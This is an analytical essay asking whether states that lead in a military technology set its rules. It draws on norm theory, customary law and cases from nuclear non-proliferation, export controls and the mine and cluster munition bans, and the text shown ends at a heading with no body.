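# Do Early Leaders in a Military Technology Shape the Norms That Follow?

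## What the question asks and how it can be answered

States that are ahead in a new military technology often say that their lead will let them write the rules for its use, and politicians use this idea to argue for money and speed. Scholars of international relations have worked for decades on the related question of where shared rules about war come from and why states keep them. The claim that leaders write the rules can be checked against roughly a century of history, in which governments have argued about submarines, chemical weapons, military satellites, armed drones and cyber operations, and each time some state was ahead.

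Kennedy (1962), then president of the United States, gave the best-known version of the claim that leaders in a technology shape its norms. In a speech on the space programme, Kennedy said the United States needed "a position of pre-eminence" to help decide whether space would be peaceful or become another battlefield. The White House now writes in its *AI Action Plan* that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, credits the United States and China with "first-mover advantages in shaping norms" for contested kinds of genetic research. Stokes (2025), a CNAS fellow, reverses the claim for military AI and argues that Washington cannot be the prime mover in the technology unless it rejoins "the race to set the rules".

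These lines make different claims, though people quote them as if they made the same one. The White House is talking about size, and CNAS about being early. Kennedy was talking about overall superiority, and claimed only that it would give the United States a chance to "help decide". The United States was also behind at the time on the measures the public watched, since the Soviet Union had launched both the first satellite and the first human into orbit. Anyone checking whether leaders set the rules must first say which state was the leader.

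### Who counts as the leader

A state can be a leader in a military technology in three ways. The first developer builds the first working military version. The first large-scale user is the first to use the weapon widely in war or in repeated operations. The strongest holder has the greatest capability when governments make a rule. A state that acquires the technology later, or stays clearly behind, is a follower.

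Submarines show that a country can lead in using a weapon without having built it early or having the most of it. France began building submarines in 1896, a year after Italy, according to *Imperial Navy I*, a history of Germany's first U-boats that calls Germany a latecomer. In 1914 Britain had the largest navy in the world, but France had slightly more submarines, 75 to Britain's 73, by the count in Osborne's *Naval Warfare* (2014). Germany had about thirty. Yet it was Germany that used submarines against merchant shipping on a large scale, as Karau (2023) recounts in *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*.

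The other four technologies are no tidier:

- Chemical weapons: Germany opened large-scale use of lethal gas with chlorine at Ypres in 1915, but when governments finished the treaty banning chemical weapons in the early 1990s, Russia and the United States held the biggest stocks.
- Space: the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States had the first working spy satellite in 1960, and American forces were the first to lean on satellites throughout a war, against Iraq in 1991.
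- Drones: Israel was flying surveillance drones over battlefields by the early 1980s, and the United States ran the first long campaign of missile strikes from drones after 2001.
- Cyber operations: outsiders cannot name the first developer, because states hide what they build. The best-known early case of physical damage is the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges that came to light in 2010, which most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, while Russia has run some of the most persistent campaigns, against Ukraine.

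So "the leader set the rule" can be true under one meaning of "leader" and false under another, even for the same weapon. Researchers also have to choose the meaning before they look at the outcome. Otherwise they can easily find some sense in which the state that got its way had been leading.

### What counts as a rule

The term "the rules" is just as vague. Three kinds of outcome matter here, and a state might shape one without influencing the others.

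A usage norm is a shared expectation about when and how a weapon may be used. One example is the old expectation that a warship must provide for the safety of a merchant crew before sinking their ship. Arms-control terms are the provisions of an agreement that limits possession, testing, deployment or use, such as what it covers, who inspects and which exceptions the parties allow. An export regime is an arrangement among suppliers about what they will sell and to whom.

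Different kinds of power help a state shape export regimes, arms-control terms and usage norms. A state that makes most of the world's supply of a weapon can do much to establish an export regime by declining to sell, at least until another seller appears. Arms-control terms need other states' signatures, so a state with a large arsenal has something to offer in return. A usage norm is harder to establish by these means, because it exists only if other governments come to think that certain conduct is wrong or acceptable.

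That last point follows from how scholars define a norm. The standard account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998), defines it as a shared standard of how actors of a certain kind, such as states, ought to behave. The sense of "ought" separates norms from other regularities. Nobody can observe that sense directly, but there is indirect evidence of it, because governments explain themselves when they go against a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the American insistence on keeping land mines in South Korea. The US government went to some trouble to justify the mines, which it would have had no reason to do if it had not recognised an emerging norm against them. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore distinguish the existence of a norm from compliance with it, so a norm can exist even while a powerful state is breaking it.

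### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle with three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

New norms emerge through the work of people called norm entrepreneurs, who hold strong views about proper conduct and try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped found what became the Red Cross. The campaign produced the first Geneva Convention and the norm that armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Dunant had no army, so he had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. They can build one for the purpose or use an existing body such as the United Nations, whose other work will then affect the resulting norm. A coalition is a group of states, often joined by campaigners,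 that takes up a rule and promotes it together.

If enough states adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink cautiously put this point at about a third of all states, but add that some states count for more than others. A state is "critical" if the norm's purpose would suffer without its support. For land mines, France and Britain were critical because both produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not.

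In the cascade that follows the tipping point, governments adopt the norm faster, even with little pressure at home, because other governments, international organisations and campaigners praise those that join and shame those that don't. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that governments respond to this out of a desire for legitimacy, conformity and esteem, because they want to look like members in good standing both abroad and to their own citizens. Their clearest numerical example is women's suffrage. Twenty states adopted it between 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls meeting, and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

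In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Officers and lawyers learn it in training and rarely consider breaking it. Few governments now debate, for example, whether medics should have immunity in war.

Finnemore and Sikkink admit the model's main gap, which is that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict when it will. The model is also harder to apply to weapons, because a third of the world's states can easily renounce something that none of them owns. When only two or three countries have the technology, each is almost by definition a critical state, so counting supporters is less informative than it was for suffrage. A strong holder of the technology therefore has real influence over whether a rule works, but that does not mean it created the rule.

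The life cycle also relies heavily on persuasion and covers less of what states routinely do. Later scholarship has tried to address this. *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, for example, aims to combine research on norms with research on practice. International lawyers began combining the two much earlier.

### How practice becomes law

Some norms become customary international law, which is unwritten and binds states whether or not they have signed anything. The fullest guide is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the United Nations' International Law Commission, a body of legal experts. For a customary rule to exist, there must be a general practice among states, and states must accept that practice as law, meaning that they follow it because they believe the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call this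 second condition *opinio juris*. Rolling out a red carpet for visiting heads of state, for example, is only a habit, because no one thinks the law requires it. The Commission calls a belief that no general practice supports "mere aspiration".

Several of the details bear directly on leaders.

The practice must be widespread, representative and close to uniform. No minimum period applies, but some time must pass, and the Commission rejects "instant custom". One state's first use of a weapon therefore cannot make law by itself, but it can create a precedent, an act that other states later copy, or cite to justify their own.

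Lawyers must pay particular attention to "specially affected States", those most involved in the activity. For shipping rules, these are coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly. The Commission says the term does not refer to relative power, so great powers do not qualify automatically. For a new weapon, the states that use it would clearly be among the specially affected, and by the same reasoning the states on whose territory others use it might be too.

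Both the states that act and those in a position to react must hold the belief. Silence can count as acceptance, but only if the silent state knew of the practice and had the time, ability and reason to respond. When weapons are secret, other states often haven't detected their use, so their silence can hardly count as acceptance.

A state that objects openly and consistently while a rule is forming, known as a persistent objector, can escape being bound by it. Its objection does not stop the rule from binding other states, unless so many object that no general practice forms. The Commission's example is the width of the territorial sea, where some states insisted on three, four or six miles while a twelve-mile limit was becoming established. Britain and the United States, the century's two great naval powers, kept to three miles until the late 1980s and then adopted twelve.

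### Three tests

Whether a leader set a rule breaks down into three smaller questions that historical evidence can answer.

Origin here means who first proposed or practised the rule. Diplomatic records and campaign histories are usually enough to establish this, though a rule can be first proposed in one country and first practised in another.

Judging who shaped a rule's content requires comparing the rule with what each government wanted before the bargaining began. Draft texts, instructions to negotiators and public positions at the opening session are evidence of those preferences. Governments tend to announce that what they signed was what they wanted, so relying on those later statements would make nearly every signatory appear successful.

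The test of endurance is whether rivals kept the rule when they had strong reasons to break it. This follows the United Nations commentary, which treats practice that runs against a state's clear interests, or burdens it heavily, as better evidence of legal belief than practice that is convenient. A rule that no state has been tempted to break has not yet faced this test, however many states have signed it. For the test to apply, a rival must have had the weapon, a reason to use it and some prospect of gain. What states say when they break a rule also matters, because openly rejecting the rule does not support it in the way that claiming an exception does. The International Court of Justice has held that a state which defends its conduct by pleading an exception strengthens the rule it appears to break.

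A norm's endurance doesn't show why rivals follow it. They may hold back because they think the rule is right or because they fear retaliation, and the two look the same from outside. Their statements only sometimes help to distinguish these motives.

A leader might propose a rule that ends up matching someone else's wishes, or get exactly the text it wanted and then see its rivals abandon it in the first hard war. The strong form of the everyday claim therefore requires that the leader proposed the rule, that the text matches what the leader wanted, and that rivals follow it. Weaker forms, in which a lead gives a state some influence over the wording, can hold if only the second is true. The same questions apply to unilateral restraint, a limit that a state accepts without requiring others to do the same. Its origin is clear, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether rivals follow.

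### Why a leader's approval proves little

The most common evidence for the claim is that successful rules tend to have the backing of powerful states. *Norm Wars* (Mazanec 2014) studied chemical and biological weapons, strategic bombing and nuclear weapons, and found that limits on a new kind of weapon emerge mainly when they fit national self-interest. How quickly and successfully they emerge depends on how well they fit the interests of powerful states.

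Even if that is right, it leaves open how the fit came about. The leader may have written the rule to suit itself. It may instead have let others write the rule and joined once the text was harmless to it or staying out had become more damaging. Or everybody may have found the weapon disappointing, in which case the leader and its rivals gave it up for the same reason and neither persuaded the other. The leader signs the treaty in all three cases, so Mazanec's finding is better evidence that powerful states affect which rules survive than that they create them.

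Timing helps to tell these apart. Sixty states, about a third of the total, supported the ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997. France and Britain, both mine producers and permanent members of the Security Council, came out for the treaty in the middle of that year, when the coalition was already large. More than 120 states signed in December, and a reader who saw only that list might well credit France and Britain. Finnemore and Sikkink say that the two countries' decisions "could well have contributed" to the late rush. That seems about right, since they may have sped up the adoption of a rule that they did not start.

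Cases in which a leading state rejects a norm are more informative than cases in which it approves. The United States first supported a mine ban, then declined to join the treaty, but the norm still spread. New Zealand, Australia and Finland pioneered women's suffrage, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later, although some of the leading campaigners were American and British. Neither norm needed the strongest state's consent to spread. But suffrage is not a weapon, and mines are cheap, old and owned by nearly every state, so neither case shows that a ban would spread as easily against the wishes of the only state able to build the weapon.

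The same caution applies when a rule fails. Leaders have often acted as blocking states, which are states that work to keep a proposed rule from being adopted. But many proposed norms never reach a tipping point, so the failure of a rule that a leader disliked does not prove that the leader caused it. Proving that requires some evidence that the rule was gaining support before the leader acted, such as governments that withdrew their support under pressure, or a draft that had broad backing but failed because adoption required consensus.

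## The case that leading states set the rules

People who think leading states set the rules can point to more than the signatures on successful treaties. They can also describe several ways that a lead in a weapon gives a state influence over how others use it. Different ways favour different kinds of leader.

### How a lead becomes influence

Leading states set rules most directly through precedent. The first state to use a weapon repeatedly and on a large scale has to answer questions that no law has settled, such as whom it may target, who gives the order and how much the government admits afterwards. Its officers write the answers into manuals and its lawyers defend them. States that acquire the weapon later have a working set of answers to follow, and governments that object have to argue against established practice. American drone strikes after 2001 and satellite flights over foreign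 territory are the usual examples.

Once talks begin, the leading state has an advantage in expertise. It knows what the weapon can do, what an inspector could detect and which limits would hurt it least, while many other delegations have never seen the weapon work. It also tends to arrive with a draft. Other governments then spend the conference amending that draft, and any provisions they don't get to stay in.

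A leading state also has a cruder kind of influence as a supplier. If it sells the weapon, or the fuel and parts the weapon needs, it can make buyers promise certain conduct or accept inspectors. This works even if a buyer doesn't believe in the rule, as long as it wants the goods and has no other supplier.

A leading state that shows restraint may persuade rivals to accept a limit that it couldn't pressure them into accepting. If the country with the best submarines offers to give them up, its rivals learn that it wants the limit enough to sacrifice its advantage. But they may also suspect that it no longer needs the submarines, or that it is trying to stop an arms race while it is ahead.

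A dominant state may also change what others believe. In *Socialization and hegemonic power*, Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990) argued that a hegemon, a state powerful enough to organise the international order around itself, can bribe and threaten weaker states but also alters what their elites think is right. They called this process socialisation. They expected it mainly after wars and political crises, when old ruling coalitions have broken up, and they expected it to depend more on winning over elites than the general public. They also expected governments to comply at first because of coercion or material inducements, with some leaders later coming to accept the principle for its own sake.

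Ikenberry and Kupchan looked at American diplomacy after both world wars and at British rule in India and Egypt. They chose failures as well as successes, and offered the cases only as a first check on whether their idea was plausible. The idea is also hard to apply to weapons, because the norms they had in mind were broad principles such as free trade and liberal democracy, and a hegemon's power comes from its whole economy and armed forces. A middling power that was first with a new weapon could hardly expect the same deference. Since 1945 the United States has often led in a new weapon while also leading in most other things, so it is hard to tell how much of its influence came from the weapon.

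### Lantis's model of norm change

*Arms and Influence* (Lantis 2016) uses American inventions as cases to describe, step by step, how leading states set the rules. Finnemore and Sikkink's account of a norm's life cycle ends when people stop arguing about the norm. Lantis asks what happens after that, when a new technology gives a powerful government a reason to reopen the argument.

In Lantis's account, change begins when leaders recognise a "techno-normative dilemma", in which a technology lets them do something useful that existing norms forbid or don't address. They then redefine their country's commitments in domestic politics. Finally, they contest the old norm in international bodies and try to get other governments to accept a substitute. Officials of a strong state drive this change from the top, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink's account starts with campaigners like Dunant.

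In the model, other states are mostly "bandwagoners", which Peters, reviewing *Arms and Influence*, explains are governments that lend their influence to the American effort. On Peters's reading, Russia and China went along with the American case for drone strikes because they wanted to run such campaigns themselves. If so, Washington gave them an argument for what they already wanted to do rather than changing their minds.

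Lantis's results are mixed. American leaders had some success in shaping norms on nuclear non-proliferation and on killing foreign adversaries by drone. Controls on sensitive nuclear exports, a code of conduct for space and the "responsibility to protect" all stayed in dispute. The last is the idea that other states should act against mass atrocities, which satellites have made easier to see. Two partial successes in five cases is a modest record, especially as Lantis chose cases in which norms already seemed to be changing. Because every case is American, the book can't show whether leading states do better than followers that want a rule changed.

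### Norms that nobody negotiates

In Lantis's model, governments still have to meet and argue. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that norms can also form without negotiation, as armed forces develop, test and use a weapon. They write about weapons that find and attack targets without further human action, but their argument would apply to other weapons too.

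They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right and are debated publicly by governments, from procedural norms. Procedural norms are standards of what is suitable inside an organisation such as an army, where people value efficiency, obedience and survival. Officers and engineers adopt a routine because it is faster or safer for their own side. As the routine spreads, people come to regard it as proper, and the standard can then pass into public debate. Protecting one's own soldiers, for instance, may start as a measure of efficiency and end up as a reason for calling a weapon legitimate. Other armed forces feel pressure to adopt the same routine to avoid falling behind, so the standard already exists in practice by the time diplomats discuss a rule.

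Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces one example to the 1960s, when militaries worried that human crews could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Designers gave machines more and more of the work of detecting and tracking targets. Operators still supervise these air defence systems, but often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force. Some 89 states now operate air defence systems of various types. Bode argues that this long practice has made a reduced human role acceptable. So when governments now promise to keep humans in control of weapons, practice has already partly defined what "control" means.

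The example is better evidence that practice creates norms than that leaders do. Bode's cases include Russian, French and American systems, and states that face the same missiles may arrive at similar designs without copying one another. Better evidence of a leader's influence would be that later adopters took over its manuals, training or justifications even though alternatives would have worked as well.

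Bode and Huelss also accept that these practices fall well short of customary law, since few states have the most advanced systems and there is little sign of a shared belief that the law permits what they do. Not all military habits favour autonomy. Armed forces depend on command and control, and the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them.

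Practice can loosen a rule as well as tighten it. Bode and Huelss expect autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for using force, partly because an attacker doesn't put its operators at risk. Loosening may be easier than tightening, because a follower that copies a leader's permissive habit gets the same military benefit, while one that copies its restraint has to give something up and trust that others will too. Politicians who say a lead will help their country shape norms usually mean that it will make others behave better. They have little reason to expect that from precedent unless their own country restrains itself first.

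### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best example for this view, although the story begins with a failure. From 1945 to 1949 the United States led in every sense. It had built the first atomic bomb, and it was the only country that had any or had used one.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, offered to give up the American nuclear monopoly if certain conditions were met. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of atomic production, inspectors would look for cheating, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violators. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the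 Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Washington had the experts, a draft and an enormously valuable concession to offer, but it still didn't get its rule. Part of the reason is that the United States would have given up its bombs only after the Soviet Union had admitted inspectors and stopped its own programme, so the offer wasn't very reassuring to Moscow.

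The leading holders did much better in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967. The other members renounce the bomb and accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Lantis calls this norm "discriminatory" and contrasts it with President Truman's initial support for international control, and perhaps elimination, of nuclear weapons. So the norm that succeeded differed considerably from the one the United States had proposed when its lead was greatest.

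Other countries had meanwhile come to depend more on the leaders. In 1946 the United States had few nuclear goods to withhold and no network of allies under its nuclear protection. By the 1960s it was exporting reactors and fuel. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that both superpowers also protected many countries without nuclear weapons, which could forgo a bomb if they trusted their protector. It also stresses that nobody could force the "have-nots" to give up the right to build one, so the rules had to meet their core interests. American influence seems to have grown with other states' dependence, even as the American lead in weapons shrank.

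### What the leader's draft was worth

Historians can test this claim more closely with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export regime that began in the 1970s, because they can compare the first American proposals with the final guidelines. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that ran with American heavy water. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections of exported nuclear supplies but did little to stop the sale of sensitive technology, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it. Records in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) show that Kissinger, the American secretary of state, approved secret talks among the main suppliers.

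American officials prepared a five-point paper for a meeting with the Soviet Union in October 1974, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum to the Secretary of State* (1974). Their proposals included denying "peaceful" nuclear explosives to states without the bomb, requiring international inspections of nuclear supplies, and placing "special restraints" on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material. According to the Wilson Center's summary, the guidelines that seven suppliers agreed on in late 1975 contained a version of each.

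Washington lost on other points. It had favoured inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those built without imports, but France refused. Kissinger's advisers noted that the United States had some leverage because it supplied France with highly enriched uranium, but Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without the French, and Kissinger promised Paris that the group would act by consensus. American officials had also proposed "stringent" conditions on exports that might worsen a conflict, but the final guidelines, which were voluntary, asked suppliers to consult each other about such cases. The National Security Archive describes the group as working on a "lowest common denominator" basis.

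The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the fuller inspection rule only after the Gulf War had revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, it made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. The United States, the early leader in nuclear weapons, played a large part in tightening the export rules and later in loosening them.

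### One leader or two?

In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives the United States most of the credit for the wider set of non-proliferation rules. She found that countries closely tied to the American-led order tended to join quickly, with little more than routine diplomacy. Those with weaker ties needed inducements or personal appeals from the White House, and hostile states faced coercion, which often failed. This somewhat resembles the socialisation that Ikenberry and Kupchan described. Miller, one of the reviewers who debated the book in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), sees more pressure in the same record. Even with Japan, a close ally, the United States and Canada implied that nuclear supplies would be at risk unless Tokyo ratified the treaty.

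In 1995 the United States secured the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and non-nuclear states got no legally binding commitments in return. Gibbons concludes that the United States did not need progress on disarmament to succeed. This is evidence against the idea that a leader wins support by making concessions, at least when it has other means of persuasion.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, describe the two superpowers as a cartel. In their theory, the superpowers could widely prevent the spread of nuclear weapons only by working together to coerce some states, which was practical only if most others complied willingly as part of a bargain. They found support for this in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out of the Nonproliferation Treaty or broke it. Nuti, in a discussion for the International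 Security Studies Forum, puts more weight on the Soviet Union's gradual achievement of strategic parity and its worry about a West German bomb.

The two-leader account is more convincing for the 1968 treaty. The American plan failed while the United States had a monopoly, and agreement came when a strong rival wanted much the same thing. Neither superpower started the process. In *Into the bargain*, Hunt begins with Ireland's 1958 proposal at the United Nations and rejects the view that superpower dominance produced the treaty. The later additions are better evidence for American leadership. Miller, in a review, thinks Gibbons shows that Washington generally took the initiative in changing the rules. Onderco, another reviewer, notes that Gibbons relied mainly on American archives, which may make American efforts look more decisive than they were. He also argues that Washington would have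 struggled to win the 1995 extension without the European Union.

Events since Russia and China stopped cooperating also suggest that one leader isn't enough. Both once helped negotiate limits on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea but now obstruct such efforts, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, though the United States also damaged them by leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, after failures in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

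A failed conference doesn't end the treaty, and most members still comply with it. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, compared with five in 1968. Sauer, another contributor to the roundtable, doubts that this counts as success, while Gibbons replies that many people had expected far more nuclear states. Miller cites several statistical studies that find the treaty limited the spread of the bomb, even after accounting for the kind of country that tends to join. On that evidence, the rule has held up fairly well.

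The first use of a weapon does not automatically set a precedent for more. The United States destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons in 1945, and no state has used them in war since. Later American restraint may have helped establish the norm against using them, and so may the fear of retaliation once the Soviet Union had its own bombs.

### What the view predicts

If leaders set the rules, their influence should be easiest to see in export regimes. A state that supplies most of a technology should be able to set the conditions of sale, and buyers should accept even conditions they dislike. Those conditions should weaken when another capable supplier appears, or when the leader wants to sell to a buyer the conditions exclude. Cases where buyers rejected a dominant supplier's rules, even though it refused to sell on other terms, would count against the view.

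If leading states set the rules, the final text of an arms-control treaty should be close to what the state strongest in the technology wanted before the talks, with exceptions for the systems it values most. Proposals it opposes should stall or leave its own forces largely untouched. The nuclear case suggests, however, that a leader far ahead of everyone else may have more trouble getting agreement than two strong states with a common interest. If so, a widening lead could make a treaty less likely.

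If leading states set the norms for how a weapon is used, we would expect later users to copy the first large-scale user's practice and justifications, whether that practice was restrained or permissive. We would expect this even when a different practice would suit them better, since otherwise they might have reached the same practice on their own. The view would be hard to defend if the leader's conduct mainly provoked other states to agree on a rule against it, or if followers ignored the leader's restraint once they had the weapon and a reason to use it.

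## The case that weaker states and coalitions set the rules

A state that is behind in a weapon usually gains the most from a limit on it. It would give up something it may not have and face one fewer threat, while the leader would give up an advantage. People who think weaker states set the rules therefore expect followers to propose limits and leaders to use their influence to seek delays and exemptions.

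Followers that hope to catch up will often oppose a freeze, though, because it keeps each state at its current level. India has long called the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair for this reason. A ban that applies to all states serves followers better.

### Why a leader might give way

Weaker states can outvote the leaders at a conference open to every government, because few states hold a new weapon and Luxembourg's vote counts as much as that of the United States. Leaders prefer forums that work by consensus, where one state can block a text, so much of the contest over a weapon is about where to hold the talks.

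Campaigners can also shift the talks from a weapon's performance, which the leader's officers know best, to its effects on people, which surgeons, deminers and survivors understand better than the officers do. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, treats this shift as a main reason for the humanitarian weapons treaties of the past thirty years. Earlier agreements between Washington and Moscow had mostly aimed at stability between the two.

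Concern for their reputation can also push powerful states to accept rules they oppose. Mantilla, a political scientist, traced how this happened at the Geneva conference of 1949 in *Lawmaking under Pressure* (2020), a history of the rules for civil wars. Britain and France had colonies to hold and did not want international law to cover rebellions, but most other delegations did. As the two became isolated, they feared looking like enemies of humane treatment, so they stopped opposing a rule outright and worked to weaken its wording instead. The resulting article forbids murder and torture in civil wars but doesn't define a civil war, so governments could deny that they were fighting one.

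Pressure from weaker states and coalitions only works on a government that cares what other governments think. It works best on one that stays in the negotiations, and a state that leads in the technology can always leave them.

### Russia calls a peace conference

In early 1898 the Russian war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, learned that Austria-Hungary was planning to buy quick-firing field guns. These guns absorbed their own recoil, so the crew did not have to aim again after each shot. Germany and France were already re-equipping, while Russia was still paying for new rifles. Kuropatkin suggested that Russia and Austria-Hungary agree not to buy the guns for ten years. Sergei Witte, the finance minister, was borrowing abroad to build railways and industry, and feared that the offer would reveal Russia's poverty. He preferred an appeal to all the powers, which the foreign minister issued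 that August in the name of Tsar Nicholas II.

The tsar may also have been sincere, although the money and the guns better explain the timing. Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw financier, had just published a six-volume study arguing that a great war would ruin everyone who fought it, and Nicholas had received him.

When twenty-six governments met at The Hague in May 1899, Russia's agenda included a freeze on armies and military budgets, and bans on new firearms, new explosives and submarines. The German military delegate replied that Germans were not collapsing under their taxes, and that a freeze on troop numbers would still let a country strengthen itself in other ways, such as building railways to its frontier. The conference agreed only that lower military spending would be desirable, and in 1900 Russia adopted its own quick-firing gun.

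Delegates did agree to smaller proposals, adopting declarations against dropping explosives from balloons, shells that spread poison gas, and bullets that expand in the body. The last was aimed at Britain, which made such "dum-dum" bullets in India and insisted that it needed them. Only the United States sided with Britain, and they lost the vote 22 to 2. Britain refused to sign but joined in 1907.

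Russia had the largest army in Europe, so it was hardly a weak state, but it was behind in one expensive weapon, and that was enough to make it behave like a follower. It got the conference but not the freeze. The bullet vote supports the view better, because a majority overruled the weapon's main holder, which later accepted the rule.

### The mine ban

By the 1990s anti-personnel mines were cheap and common, so no state led in them as the United States had once led in atomic bombs. The most powerful states that held them were Russia, China and the United States. A 1980 United Nations convention restricted mines but did not ban them. Talks in 1995 and 1996 to tighten it changed little, because they required consensus and the heaviest users would not agree to stricter limits.

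Six campaigning organisations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In October 1996 Canada held a strategy meeting in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months and sign a finished treaty. Canada, Austria, Norway and other small and middle powers worked with the campaigners and avoided forums that required consensus, and Austria wrote the draft treaty.

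The final negotiations on the treaty banning anti-personnel mines took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States came late and asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of several years, a right to withdraw in wartime, and a narrower definition of anti-personnel mines that would exclude those it packed with its anti-tank mines. The coalition refused to reopen the core of the text, and the United States declined to join. The treaty has no exception for Korea and allows no reservations. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends.

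Judged by its content, the Mine Ban Treaty is about as clear a defeat as a strong holder of a weapon has suffered. But American politicians helped start the movement that produced it, then lost control of the result. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and President Clinton called for their eventual elimination in 1994, before most of the coalition supported a ban. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls Clinton "an early champion" of a treaty.

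### The cluster munitions ban

Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, many of which fail to go off and can kill people who find them later. After Israel used large numbers of them in Lebanon in 2006, campaigners and several governments asked for talks on a ban in the same consensus forum that had disappointed them over mines. Its members agreed only to further discussion. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them promised a treaty by the end of 2008.

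Several states wanted exemptions for cluster munition models they considered reliable. Campaigners asked them to prove that the models were reliable, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), which took part. Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity, had found that about 10% of submunitions failed to explode and that 25% of those with a self-destruct device did not work as intended. In the last week of talks, in Dublin in May 2008, Britain gave up the types it had been trying to keep.

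The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but Washington still influenced the text. It worried that its allies could no longer fight beside American forces, and those allies obtained an article letting members conduct joint operations with states that use the weapon. The convention also exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each one can find a single target and disarm itself. A leader can therefore lose the main argument without attending the negotiations and still win concessions through its allies.

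### What the states outside did next

Bower argues in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court, that a treaty can restrain states that never joined it. In Bower's account, a treaty that most states have joined changes what counts as normal conduct. States outside the treaty then have to adapt or explain themselves, and many do some of both.

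The United States is Bower's best example. According to Abramson, it produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until 2024. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's own yearly survey, reports that over 50 states once made these mines and up to 40 have stopped, including four outside the treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). Each year the United Nations General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the treaty. The vote was 142 to none with 18 abstentions in 1997, and 173 to 1 with 14 abstentions in 2024, when Russia cast the only vote against.

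These figures somewhat overstate the treaty's influence. The American export ban came five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused it, though it may have helped keep the ban in place. States can also vote for the resolution without changing their policies. Singapore votes for it but remains on the campaign's list of producers and argues that a blanket ban may be counterproductive. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the survey began in 1999, and Russia has laid them across Ukraine.

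Restraint has been weaker with cluster munitions. US law bars the sale or transfer of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%, as Welch (2026) reminded the Senate in *Statement on Cluster Munitions*. Congress first passed that limit in late 2007, while the coalition was negotiating the convention. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production and told investors that the political environment had made it hard to get foreign sales approved. But President Biden waived the limit for Ukraine, and Human Rights Watch (2025) counts at least seven transfers that the United States announced between July 2023 and October 2024. Israel said in 2020 that its last manufacturer had stopped production, but the country has since resumed it under a contract with the US Department of Defense, according to Mines Action Canada (2026), which also reports new production in eight other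 countries, all outside the convention.

Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use of these weapons by any member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions since 2008, while Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all non-members, used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

### Do the bans bind only states that can spare the weapon?

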